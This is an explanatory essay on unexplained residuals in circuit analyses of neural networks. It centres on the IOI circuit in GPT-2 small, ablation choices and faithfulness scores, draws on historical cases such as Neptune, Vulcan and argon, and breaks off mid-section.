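# Unexplained residuals in circuit analyses of neural networks: missing mechanism or noise

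## Circuits, ablation and three kinds of unexplained residual

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. One of its main methods is circuit analysis, in which a researcher picks a narrow behavior, looks for the few internal parts that produce it, and describes what each part does. The description almost never accounts for all of the behavior. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behavior, though they cite no particular experiment for this rough range. The part that a circuit analysis doesn't explain is its unexplained residual, which may come from a mechanism that nobody has found yet or from the way the researcher measured.

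### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position's vector separately and adds the result back to that vector.

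Since every component adds and none overwrites, the vector at a position is a running total. Researchers call it the residual stream. (The "residual" in that name refers to the additive connections and has nothing to do with an unexplained residual.) For a model with L layers, the final value is

h(L) = h(0) + Σₖ [ Attnₖ + MLPₖ ], with k running from 1 to L,

where h(0) is the starting vector and Attnₖ is the sum of what all the heads in layer k add. The model rescales this total and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are the logits. A further step exponentiates them and turns them into probabilities for the next token.

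The sum makes circuit analysis possible because it lets a researcher measure a component's direct effect, which is how much its term in the sum changes a given logit. But every later component also takes the running total as input, so a head in layer 3 can have almost no direct effect and still matter a great deal through what it changes in layers 4 to 12.

Researchers can draw a model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. A circuit is a sparse subgraph that a researcher claims is responsible for a given behavior. Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the nodes are most often attention heads and whole MLPs, though other analysts use single neurons or learned features.

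### The running example: indirect object identification

The most studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analyzed GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 124 million parameters (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026). *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the circuit as a reference case.

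The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. It ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, but gave it a mean probability of only 49%, because many other words can also follow "gave a drink to". Those words don't affect the logit difference, which compares only the two names.

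There are also technical reasons to use the logit difference. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most effects of an intervention add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and flatten the rest. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer, such as those found in IOI.

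A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same. They started at the logits and worked backwards, replacing one head's output along one path with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and watching how far the logit difference fell. In the order in which the model computes it, the story goes like this (a label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero):

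- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". They add a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- At the last word of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on. It steers the next group of heads away from both occurrences of "John".
- The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the name that remains, and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary".
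- Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) do the reverse, and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model large losses when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also described the steering step quantitatively. They found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. By swapping in outputs from altered sentences, they could keep or invert each signal, and could also replace the identity signal with one for an unrelated name. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 × (position) + 0.99 × (identity), where each variable is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and identity is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it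 had preferred "Mary". The mean error of the fit was 7% of the original logit difference, so even this formula leaves a small residual.

Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition, and eight backup name movers matter mainly when the regular ones are removed. These bring the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 heads. The paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% because it counts each head only at the token position where it contributes.

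Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they tested the circuit, so whatever the MLPs contribute counts toward the circuit's success, although nobody has explained it. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the behavior. The MLPs' contribution could be large, since in the circuits that Li and Subramani extracted automatically from a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs were about 4% of the available nodes and up to 41% of a circuit.

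### Ablation

To find out whether 26 heads are enough, the experimenter has to run the model without the others. Each head's output is one term in a sum, so removing a head means putting something else in its place. Replacing a component's output in this way is called ablation, and there are three common versions. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on a different prompt.

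The choice of ablation method affects the result. Zero ablation substitutes an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may rely on that vector, and removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used means instead. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes only what varies, so the choice of reference set matters. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that some name occurs twice, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template to preserve the grammar.

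A resampled value is one the component did actually produce, but for another sentence, so it can carry false information into this one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the component's information about the prompt. To estimate how much of the usual damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harms the model least. Any constant deletes all information about the prompt, so damage beyond that minimum must come from the replacement value. On IOI, for the median component, the least harmful constant caused 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Taken at face value, these results mean that most of the importance these methods assign to a single component is an effect of the replacement value.

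Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure ablations on a scale. They gave models matched pairs of true and false statements and looked at components that distinguish the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 3, carries no signal either way. The dose λ is the signed distance from that midpoint, scaled so that 4 is +1 and 2 is −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, far beyond the value for a false statement, so the ablation introduces a strong opposite signal instead of removing the original one. The dose from zero or mean ablation depends on the component and the prompt, and experimenters seldom check it.

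There is also no shared convention. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven well-known studies, including the IOI work, and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect.

### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and MLPs are large units, and their individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers have therefore turned to a different kind of part. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each direction, or feature, stands for something a person can recognize. With x for the activation vector, the SAE computes

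f = σ( E(x − b) + c ) and SAE(x) = Df + b.

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and f, which is much longer than x, gives the amount of each. Training reduces the squared distance between x and SAE(x) while limiting the number of active features (nonzero entries of f), either with a penalty or by keeping only the k largest entries. Barez and colleagues say k usually ranges from 32 to 150.

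These two demands conflict. A few dozen directions have to approximate a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and they do not reproduce it exactly. The difference, x − SAE(x), is the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call it "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, and study it because they think its contents are worth examining. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of x from its mean. An FVU of 0.2 means that the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variation in the activations.

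### Three kinds of unexplained residual

The most familiar kind of unexplained residual is a performance gap, which experimenters measure by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the result with the full model. For indirect object identification (IOI), the gap was 0.46 out of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it. The gap is averaged over prompts and given in logits or as a percentage of the full model's score. If the circuit omits one head that helps performance and another that hurts it, their effects on the gap can cancel.

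Compensation after ablation appears in the opposite experiment, which removes the components that the explanation names. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers and expected the behavior to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. This residual is also measured in logits, but it is the expected drop minus the observed drop. It therefore depends on the prediction and the type of ablation as well as the measurement. It also describes a damaged model, and the intact model may never compute in that way.

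Reconstruction error is a vector at each token position, defined without reference to any model behavior. FVU counts variation in every direction equally, whether or not any later component responds to it. A researcher can replace x with SAE(x) in the running model and measure the increase in prediction loss, but that is a third unit, and it is usually measured on ordinary text rather than IOI prompts.

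These figures come from different measurements, so they can't be added as shares of one total. The missing 13% of the IOI score comes from running only the circuit's heads, while the 5% drop comes from removing three heads and leaving everything else running. An FVU of 0.13 would not match the 13% either, because a large reconstruction error may lie in directions that don't affect the predicted name, and a small one may contain the signal that determines it. The same missing piece can also be counted more than once. If an SAE has no feature for the position of the repeated name, that signal ends up in the reconstruction error, and its absence from the SAE's features also causes a performance gap in a circuit built from them.

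## Inferring a hidden cause from what is left over

Researchers who read an unexplained residual as evidence of an undiscovered mechanism are using a form of argument that the astronomer John Herschel described in his *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy* (1831). When several causes act at once, the investigator works out the effect of each known cause, subtracts these effects from the observation, and looks for the cause of the remainder. Herschel called the remainder a residual phenomenon and thought that the science of his day advanced mainly by this method.

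One of Herschel's examples was Encke's comet, which kept returning slightly earlier than it would have under gravity alone. He reported the usual explanation, that a thin medium filling space resisted the comet's motion. Astronomers now attribute the early returns to the push of gas escaping from the comet. Subtracting the effect of gravity had correctly shown that a cause was missing, but that cause was in the comet itself, which astronomers thought they had already accounted for.

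John Stuart Mill called this procedure the method of residues in *A System of Logic* (1843). Suppose causes A, B and C together produce a total effect Y, and earlier experiments have shown that A produces a and B produces b. Then the effect of C can be calculated as c = Y − a − b, without an experiment on C. Mill required that the earlier experiments be sound and that C be the only other cause that could account for the remainder. Because nobody can be quite certain of the second condition, he wanted an independent check, either by producing C separately and observing its effect or by deducing its effect from known laws.

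### Neptune, Vulcan and argon

In the early nineteenth century Uranus strayed from its calculated path, and the astronomer Alexis Bouvard suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the law of gravity was correct and calculated where such a planet would have to be. In September 1846 he sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune within one degree of it on the night he received the letter. The sighting was the independent check that Mill asked for, since Galle could see Neptune without knowing about the errors in Uranus's orbit.

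Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun, its perihelion, gradually moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier found 38 arcseconds more than he could explain, which later astronomers corrected to 43. He inferred that a planet or a group of asteroids orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. When an amateur astronomer reported seeing an object cross the Sun, Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed that it existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds from general relativity, without any extra body. The discrepancy was real, but it arose because Newton's law of gravity, which Le Verrier had used in his calculations, is slightly inaccurate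 that close to the Sun.

The third case comes from *Argon*, an 1895 lecture in which the physicist Lord Rayleigh described weighing nitrogen. He removed the oxygen from air with ammonia, then repeated the work with hot copper, the more usual method, expecting the same result. The gas from the copper method was heavier by one part in a thousand, a discrepancy he said he regarded "only with disgust and impatience". Leftover oxygen could have made the gas too heavy, but Rayleigh calculated that this would take about 1% oxygen, and he could detect none.

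Rayleigh next made the discrepancy larger. In the ammonia method, about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia and the rest from air. He replaced the air with pure oxygen, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia, and the discrepancy grew about fivefold, to half a percent. He then prepared nitrogen from air in three ways and from chemical compounds in five, and weighed each sample in the same globe. Atmospheric nitrogen averaged 2.3102 grams and chemical nitrogen 2.2990 grams. The gap of 0.0112 grams was seven times the largest difference between any two chemical samples and about 37 times the largest difference between any two atmospheric ones. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, the possible weighing error was a fiftieth of the gap.

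These weighings didn't show which of the two gases was abnormal. Rayleigh at first suspected that some of the chemical nitrogen had split into single atoms, which would make it too light. Such atoms should recombine with time, so he stored the gas for eight months and weighed it again. Its density hadn't changed, which pointed to something heavy in the atmospheric gas. He learned that Henry Cavendish, in the eighteenth century, had been unable to absorb about 1/120 of the nitrogen he took from air. Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay removed the nitrogen and collected the remainder, a new element that they called argon. It made up about 1% of atmospheric nitrogen and, according to the Nobel Prize speech, was nearly one and a half times as dense. At that density, 1% argon makes the mixture about half a percent denser, which matches the gap between atmospheric and chemical nitrogen.

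The size of a residual was a poor guide to its cause in these cases. About 7% of the movement of Mercury's perihelion was unexplained, yet no undiscovered body was responsible, while a discrepancy of half a percent in the density of nitrogen led to the discovery of a new element.

### The argument applied to a network

In a circuit analysis, the total effect is the full model's score, the known causes are the components in the circuit, and the remainder is the performance gap. For IOI the three numbers are 3.56, 3.10 and 0.46. To get from the 0.46 to an undiscovered mechanism, a researcher needs four premises:

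1. The researcher has measured the contribution of the known components correctly.
2. Contributions add, so subtracting the known ones leaves the contribution of the others.
3. The remainder is larger than the measurement error.
4. The remainder has a cause that somebody could describe as a mechanism.

A mistake in measuring the known part can create a false remainder. After the discovery of Neptune, Uranus still seemed to stray slightly, and Percival Lowell proposed another planet to explain it. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto, which turned out to be far too light to have the effect. The discrepancies disappeared when astronomers used Voyager 2's 1989 flight past Neptune to correct their figure for Neptune's mass, which had been slightly too high. In circuit analysis, the choice of replacement value can cause a similar error. Li and Janson attributed most of the damage from ablating a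 typical IOI component to the value that replaced it. A researcher who mistakes that damage for the component's contribution will overestimate the contribution, which can hide a real remainder as easily as an underestimate can create a false one. An incomplete description of a component can also leave a remainder. If a head that copies names does a second job as well, an account that covers only the copying will leave something unexplained even though the head is already on the list, much as the gas from Encke's comet did.

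The easiest of these problems to deal with is the measurement error that comes from using a limited number of prompts. If the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation s, its average over n independent prompts has a standard error of s/√n. Suppose s is 2 logits. With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.2, so a gap of 0.46 is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive. With 10,000 prompts it is 0.02, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. But more prompts don't help with an error that affects every measurement in the same way. Rayleigh could have weighed a contaminated gas a thousand times and got the same wrong answer. He guarded against this by preparing nitrogen through several chemical routes, which were unlikely to share an impurity. The equivalent in a network is to repeat the analysis with several kinds of ablation and several sets of prompts.

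A remainder can be real and still have no describable mechanism. Mill discussed a similar case in medicine, where so many influences affect a patient's recovery that each usually has a small share, and recoveries don't closely follow any one of them. Many causes can still share one short description. The asteroids Le Verrier suggested would all have circled in the same region and pulled according to the same law. A hundred unrelated neurons that each slightly change the logits for a different reason have no such description.

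### Why subtraction is the weakest step

Mill's chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* discusses when the effects of separate causes add. In his example, a body pushed north by one force and east by another travels exactly as far in each direction as it would have under that force alone. Chemical effects don't add this way, since nobody could predict the properties of water by adding those of hydrogen and oxygen. Mill considered additive effects the general rule and chemistry an exception.

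There is less reason to expect effects to add in neural networks. The components of a transformer do add their outputs to the residual stream, but each later component processes the sum nonlinearly. An attention head exponentiates its attention scores and normalizes them to a fixed total, an MLP applies a nonlinear function, and the final rescaling divides the whole vector by its size. Engineers include such steps on purpose. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of MLP layers could do no more than a single matrix.

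The consequence for the performance gap takes one line of algebra. Let F(S) be the score when only the components in the set S run normally and the experimenter ablates all the others. Call the circuit C and everything else R, and write ∅ for the case where the experimenter ablates everything. Then

F(C and R) − F(C) = [ F(R) − F(∅) ] + I,

where I = F(C and R) − F(C) − F(R) + F(∅).

The left side is the performance gap. The bracket is what the omitted components achieve on their own, and I is the interaction, the part of the score that appears or disappears only when both groups are present. If the two groups' effects were additive, I would be zero and the gap would be due entirely to R. When I isn't zero, part of the gap is due to the combination, and we can't tell from the experiment how to divide that part between the two groups.

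When contributions don't add up, a residual can appear although no component is missing, and a missing component can leave no residual. Two very small networks show this. Each has two components, P and Q, and a full score of 10. In the first, the score is 10 if both components work and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the score by 10, so the measured contributions add up to 20 and the remainder is −10. In the second, either component is enough by itself. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so the contributions add up to 0 and the remainder is the whole score, although the researcher has tested every component. If the researcher instead calls P the circuit and ablates Q, the gap is 0, although Q is a complete second way to do the task. The later MLPs in IOI resemble the second network, since removing any one of them has little effect but the model can't do the task when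 all of them are removed.

Measuring all the interactions isn't practical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, before counting MLPs or larger groups. Interactions are also hard to notice, because each one changes the same logit difference as every other effect and so looks like one more contribution. By contrast, when causes combine chemically, as Mill pointed out, the experimenter can see at once that something new has appeared, because water doesn't resemble hydrogen or oxygen.

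Mill also anticipated a partial remedy. Causes that change each other's behavior when they combine may then act as a unit, and the effects of such units can add. The steering signals in IOI seem to work this way. Several heads produce them jointly, yet the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted adds the two signals and comes close to the measured values. Whether subtraction is sound may therefore depend on how the network is divided into parts, so researchers have to test it for the division they use.

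### What "noise" means when nothing is random

In physics and engineering, noise usually means random variation in the thing being measured. A trained network has almost none, because the same weights and input produce the same logits every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. (Chatbots vary their answers because the surrounding software randomly samples each token after the network computes the logits.) A researcher who calls a residual "noise" must therefore mean something else, and there are at least four possibilities.

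An invented network makes the possible causes of a residual easier to tell apart. The network chooses between two answers, each right equally often, and its score on a prompt is the logit difference. A researcher claims that heads A and B form the circuit, sets every other output to zero, and measures an average score of 9, compared with 10 for the full network. This 10% shortfall could have several causes.

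The researcher may have used too few prompts. Suppose A and B together add 9 on every prompt, while another head, E, adds 5 on half of all possible prompts and subtracts 5 on the rest, so its average over all prompts is 0. The researcher tested 25 prompts, and E happened to add 5 on 15 of them, so its average was (15 × 5 − 10 × 5)/25 = 1. The standard error is 5/√25 = 1, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. With 2,500 prompts the standard error would be 0.1, and the gap would almost certainly shrink to a small fraction of a point. This sampling error affects only the average. E's effect on each prompt is real, and anyone studying single prompts would have to explain it.

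The shortfall could also be an artefact of the intervention. Suppose A adds 6 to the score and B adds 3 + d, where d is the output of a head D and equals 1 on every prompt. The intact network scores 10. If the researcher sets D's output to zero, B adds only 3 and the score falls to 9. But D's output never changes, so it carries no information about the prompt, and replacing it with its average returns the score to 10. Testing more prompts with D's output set to zero would leave the gap at 1, because the gap comes from the choice of replacement.

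In another version A and B again add 9, and the remaining 1 comes from 200 small units that add an average of 0.005 each. Every unit helps on some prompts and hurts on others, and nobody has found a pattern in which does what. More prompts don't remove this gap. Nor does any constant replacement, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt and a constant always favors the same one. Restoring 20 typical units recovers about 0.1. This is structureless error, and the best available description of it is the list of all the units' effects. (In some small models, researchers have proved an upper limit on the total of such errors without explaining them one by one.)

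A researcher's descriptive vocabulary can also be too coarse. Suppose B adds 4, and A adds between 4 and 8, rising linearly with the distance between two words. If all values in that range are equally likely, A adds 6 on average and the network scores 10. The researcher describes A with a dictionary of two features, worth 4 and 6, and uses the larger one that doesn't exceed the true value. Replacing A with this description lowers its average to 5 and the score to 9. Features spaced half as far apart would halve the loss, but no finite number of them would remove it. Yet A can be described completely in one sentence by saying that its effect rises linearly with distance. The loss arises because the dictionary's features don't fit A's behavior, not because the network is disordered.

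Finally, the shortfall may come from a missing mechanism. A and B add 9, and a head C that the researcher overlooked adds 4 when the prompt is a question. A quarter of prompts are questions, so C adds 1 on average. In this case, a short rule predicts which prompts will show a shortfall and how large it will be, including untested prompts.

In all of these cases, a researcher would report that the circuit recovers 90% of the score. The cases differ in what happens when the researcher changes the number of prompts, the replacement value or the terms of the description. Whether the remainder counts as structureless error or a missing mechanism also depends on how hard anyone has looked for a pattern. If somebody discovered that all 200 small units respond to the length of the sentence, one rule would replace the list, and what had looked like error would be a mechanism. Researchers generally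 can't prove that no such rule exists. The digits of π, for example, look random in standard statistical tests, but a short program generates them. Mathematicians measure how far a list can be compressed by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no algorithm can compute this length for every list.

### A cause is not necessarily a mechanism

Some people will reasonably expect every substantial residual to yield a mechanism eventually. The network is deterministic, and a researcher can read every weight and intermediate value in GPT-2 small, whereas Rayleigh had to isolate a gas he couldn't see. Those numbers exactly determine the difference between the circuit and the full model on each prompt. The omitted components also help on average. Accidental effects would hurt about as often as they helped and would largely cancel, so a steady contribution toward the right answer suggests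 that training produced it. The history of argon is also a reason not to give up early, because more than a century passed between Cavendish's small leftover bubble of gas and Rayleigh's explanation of it.

The opposing view accepts that the residual has a cause but denies that this makes it a missing mechanism. The full calculation behind a single logit, with all 124 million parameters, would contain the complete cause of that logit without helping anyone predict the next one. Similarly, when a coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, physical forces determine every toss, but the 20 extra heads have no cause beyond those of the separate tosses, and nobody would look for a mechanism behind them. A mechanism has to be organized. Its description must be shorter than a list of its effects, and it must hold on prompts that weren't used to find it. Even a consistently helpful residual may not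 meet this standard. Training could have produced 200 unrelated behaviors, each slightly useful for a different word. Their common origin in training would explain why they help, but they would share no computation inside the network.

The second view seems right about what determinism can establish. Determinism guarantees a cause for every residual, including those made up of 200 unrelated habits, so it gives no reason to expect a mechanism in any particular one. A small residual can still be worth investigating. Suppose a head in the invented network subtracts 20 points on one prompt in a thousand and does nothing on the others. It lowers the average score by 0.02, or 0.2%, which most researchers would ignore. But on the prompts where it acts, a score of 10 becomes −10 and the network gives the wrong answer.

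## What the missing part of a faithfulness score measures

Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the mean logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) for that of the circuit C when mean ablation replaces every head outside it. The performance gap for IOI is

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46.

This is 13% of the full model's score, so the circuit recovers the other 87%. A comparison in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 13% is the share of the mechanism nobody has found yet.

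### A cruder circuit with a better score

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It left out all eight backup name movers and both negative name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, or about 3% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 13% for their proposed circuit. But the naive circuit was easier to prove incomplete, because when they removed the same heads from both it and the full model, the model often kept much more of its performance than the circuit did.

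The naive circuit scores well because the heads it omits have opposing effects. Omitting a head that favors the correct name lowers the circuit's score, and omitting a negative name mover raises it. If contributions add, and a circuit omits helpful heads that contribute 0.60 in total and harmful heads that contribute −0.50, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's is 0.10. Adding the harmful heads to the circuit increases the gap to 0.60, even though the circuit now leaves out less of the model.

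Something similar happened in the real model. Wang and colleagues give only the size of the naive circuit's gap, not whether it was positive or negative, so its score was either 3.46 or 3.66. The larger circuit scored 3.10, so the added heads lowered the score by 0.36 or 0.56. A researcher who judged circuits only by the gap would have had a reason to exclude the negative name movers, even though they are among the heads with the strongest direct effects on the output.

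### One average, several kinds of failure

Errors can also cancel between prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of exactly 3.56 on every prompt, and compare three invented circuits that all average 3.10:

- The uniform circuit scores 3.10 on every prompt. It always prefers the correct name, at odds of 22 to 1 instead of 35 to 1.
- The patchy circuit matches the full model on 87% of prompts and scores 0 on the other 13%, where it has no preference between the names.
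- The erratic circuit scores 5.10 on half of the prompts and 1.10 on the other half, so it never matches the model.

All three circuits recover 87%, but they call for different follow-up work. With the patchy circuit, a researcher would look for something the failed prompts have in common, and might find a mechanism that only those prompts use. The uniform circuit has no separate group of failed prompts to study. Averaging the absolute error over prompts would distinguish the erratic circuit, with a mean of 2.00, from the other two, which both have a mean of 0.46. To tell those two apart, the researcher has to look at the scores of individual prompts.

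Miller and colleagues measured recovery on each prompt for the IOI circuit. Recoveries for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behavior on average but not on many single prompts, and recommended that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

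Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the extreme values are mostly harmless. The percentage recovered is the circuit's logit difference between the two answers divided by the full model's, which is close to zero on some prompts. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the percentage recovered is 10,100%. The same error of one logit would give 128% on a prompt where the model's logit difference is 3.56.

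To test this explanation, they found a separate circuit for every prompt, so that no circuit had to suit several prompts. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The scores still varied widely. For one prompt, a circuit of 31 connections missed the model's behavior by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%. The worst percentages came from prompts where the model's response was weakest, and the error before division tended to be smaller on those prompts.

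Wu and colleagues also found a reason why the omitted connections matter more on weak prompts. When a prompt produces a stronger response, most of the increase comes from the few most important connections, while the many minor ones contribute about as much as before. The minor connections, which a circuit leaves out, therefore make up a larger share of the total on a weak prompt. That part of the shortfall is real, but it comes from many small effects.

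Near-zero denominators account well for recoveries of 10,000%, but less convincingly for the spread among the middle half of the IOI prompts. GPT-2 small usually scores the correct name several logits above the wrong one, so near-zero denominators should be rare, and some of the IOI circuit's inconsistency is probably genuine.

### The ablation sets part of the task

Miller and colleagues also kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. One choice was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component, whereas ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives from that head. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. They had also specified the token positions at which each head matters, so the experimenter must also choose whether to respect those positions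 or ignore them.

| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher with each increase |
| Put the repeated name first in the sentence, as in "John and Mary … John" | Higher than with "Mary and John … John" |
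| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The faithfulness score also depends on how results from the same experiment are averaged. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1 on the same prompts. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

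The test closest to Wang and colleagues' claim ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so there is no missing performance to explain in that test. The circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so either the omitted connections reduce that preference on balance or their replacement values increase it. Miller and colleagues point out that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made the original researchers much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

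Two further circuits proved just as sensitive. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues ablated its edges, mean ablation gave much better results than resample ablation. The other helps a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy fell to about a third, which is what guessing would achieve. With resample ablation it fell to 0%, and it was also 0% when only the components outside the circuit were ablated. The replacement activations came from prompts about players of a different sport, so they pushed the model toward a wrong answer. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to give a complete account, so the result doesn't refute them.)

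Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler called Tracr generates from a written program. One program computes, at each position in a string of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". In the compiled network, a connection from the input to an attention head carries only the letters' positions, which are the same for every string. Resample ablation therefore replaces this information with an identical copy and does no damage, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the program fail.

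Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on the type of ablation. Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods that used resample ablation, but compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation, so all three methods seemed to miss part of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges and compared all three with the circuit required under resample ablation. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

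They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it only has to choose the right name. Omitting the same head could therefore lower the faithfulness score under one ablation but not the other.

### How much of the gap comes from the replacement values

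When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the thousands of replaced values may together interfere with the parts that remain. To see how much this matters, Li and Janson tested whole circuits with optimal ablation, which replaces values with the least harmful constants. They measured the remaining damage as the divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less divergence than the best under an ablation that copies activations from a matching sentence with different names. It had 62% less than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resample ablation.

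Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant, so some reduction was guaranteed. But the size of the reduction in the experiment suggests that much of the usual gap comes from the replacement values and not from the loss of what the omitted components contribute. The divergence left under optimal ablation is a better estimate of that loss, although even the best constant may somewhat distort what later components compute.

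The circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand also looked better or worse depending on the ablation method. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less divergence than theirs, while under the other methods, automatically chosen circuits with fewer edges had 84 to 85% less. A reader of those other results would conclude that the researchers had missed most of what matters, but the optimal ablation result suggests that they had found most of it. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, arguing that a carefully studied circuit ought to do fairly well. That argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is good, which the test was partly supposed to establish.

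### Similar scores from different circuits

Most circuits in recent work come from automatic search, which adds another source of variation. A standard method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each edge would change the output. It averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines how much the resulting circuit depends on the choice of prompts.

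The exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, calculated one prompt at a time, often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean. An edge near the cutoff could therefore easily enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

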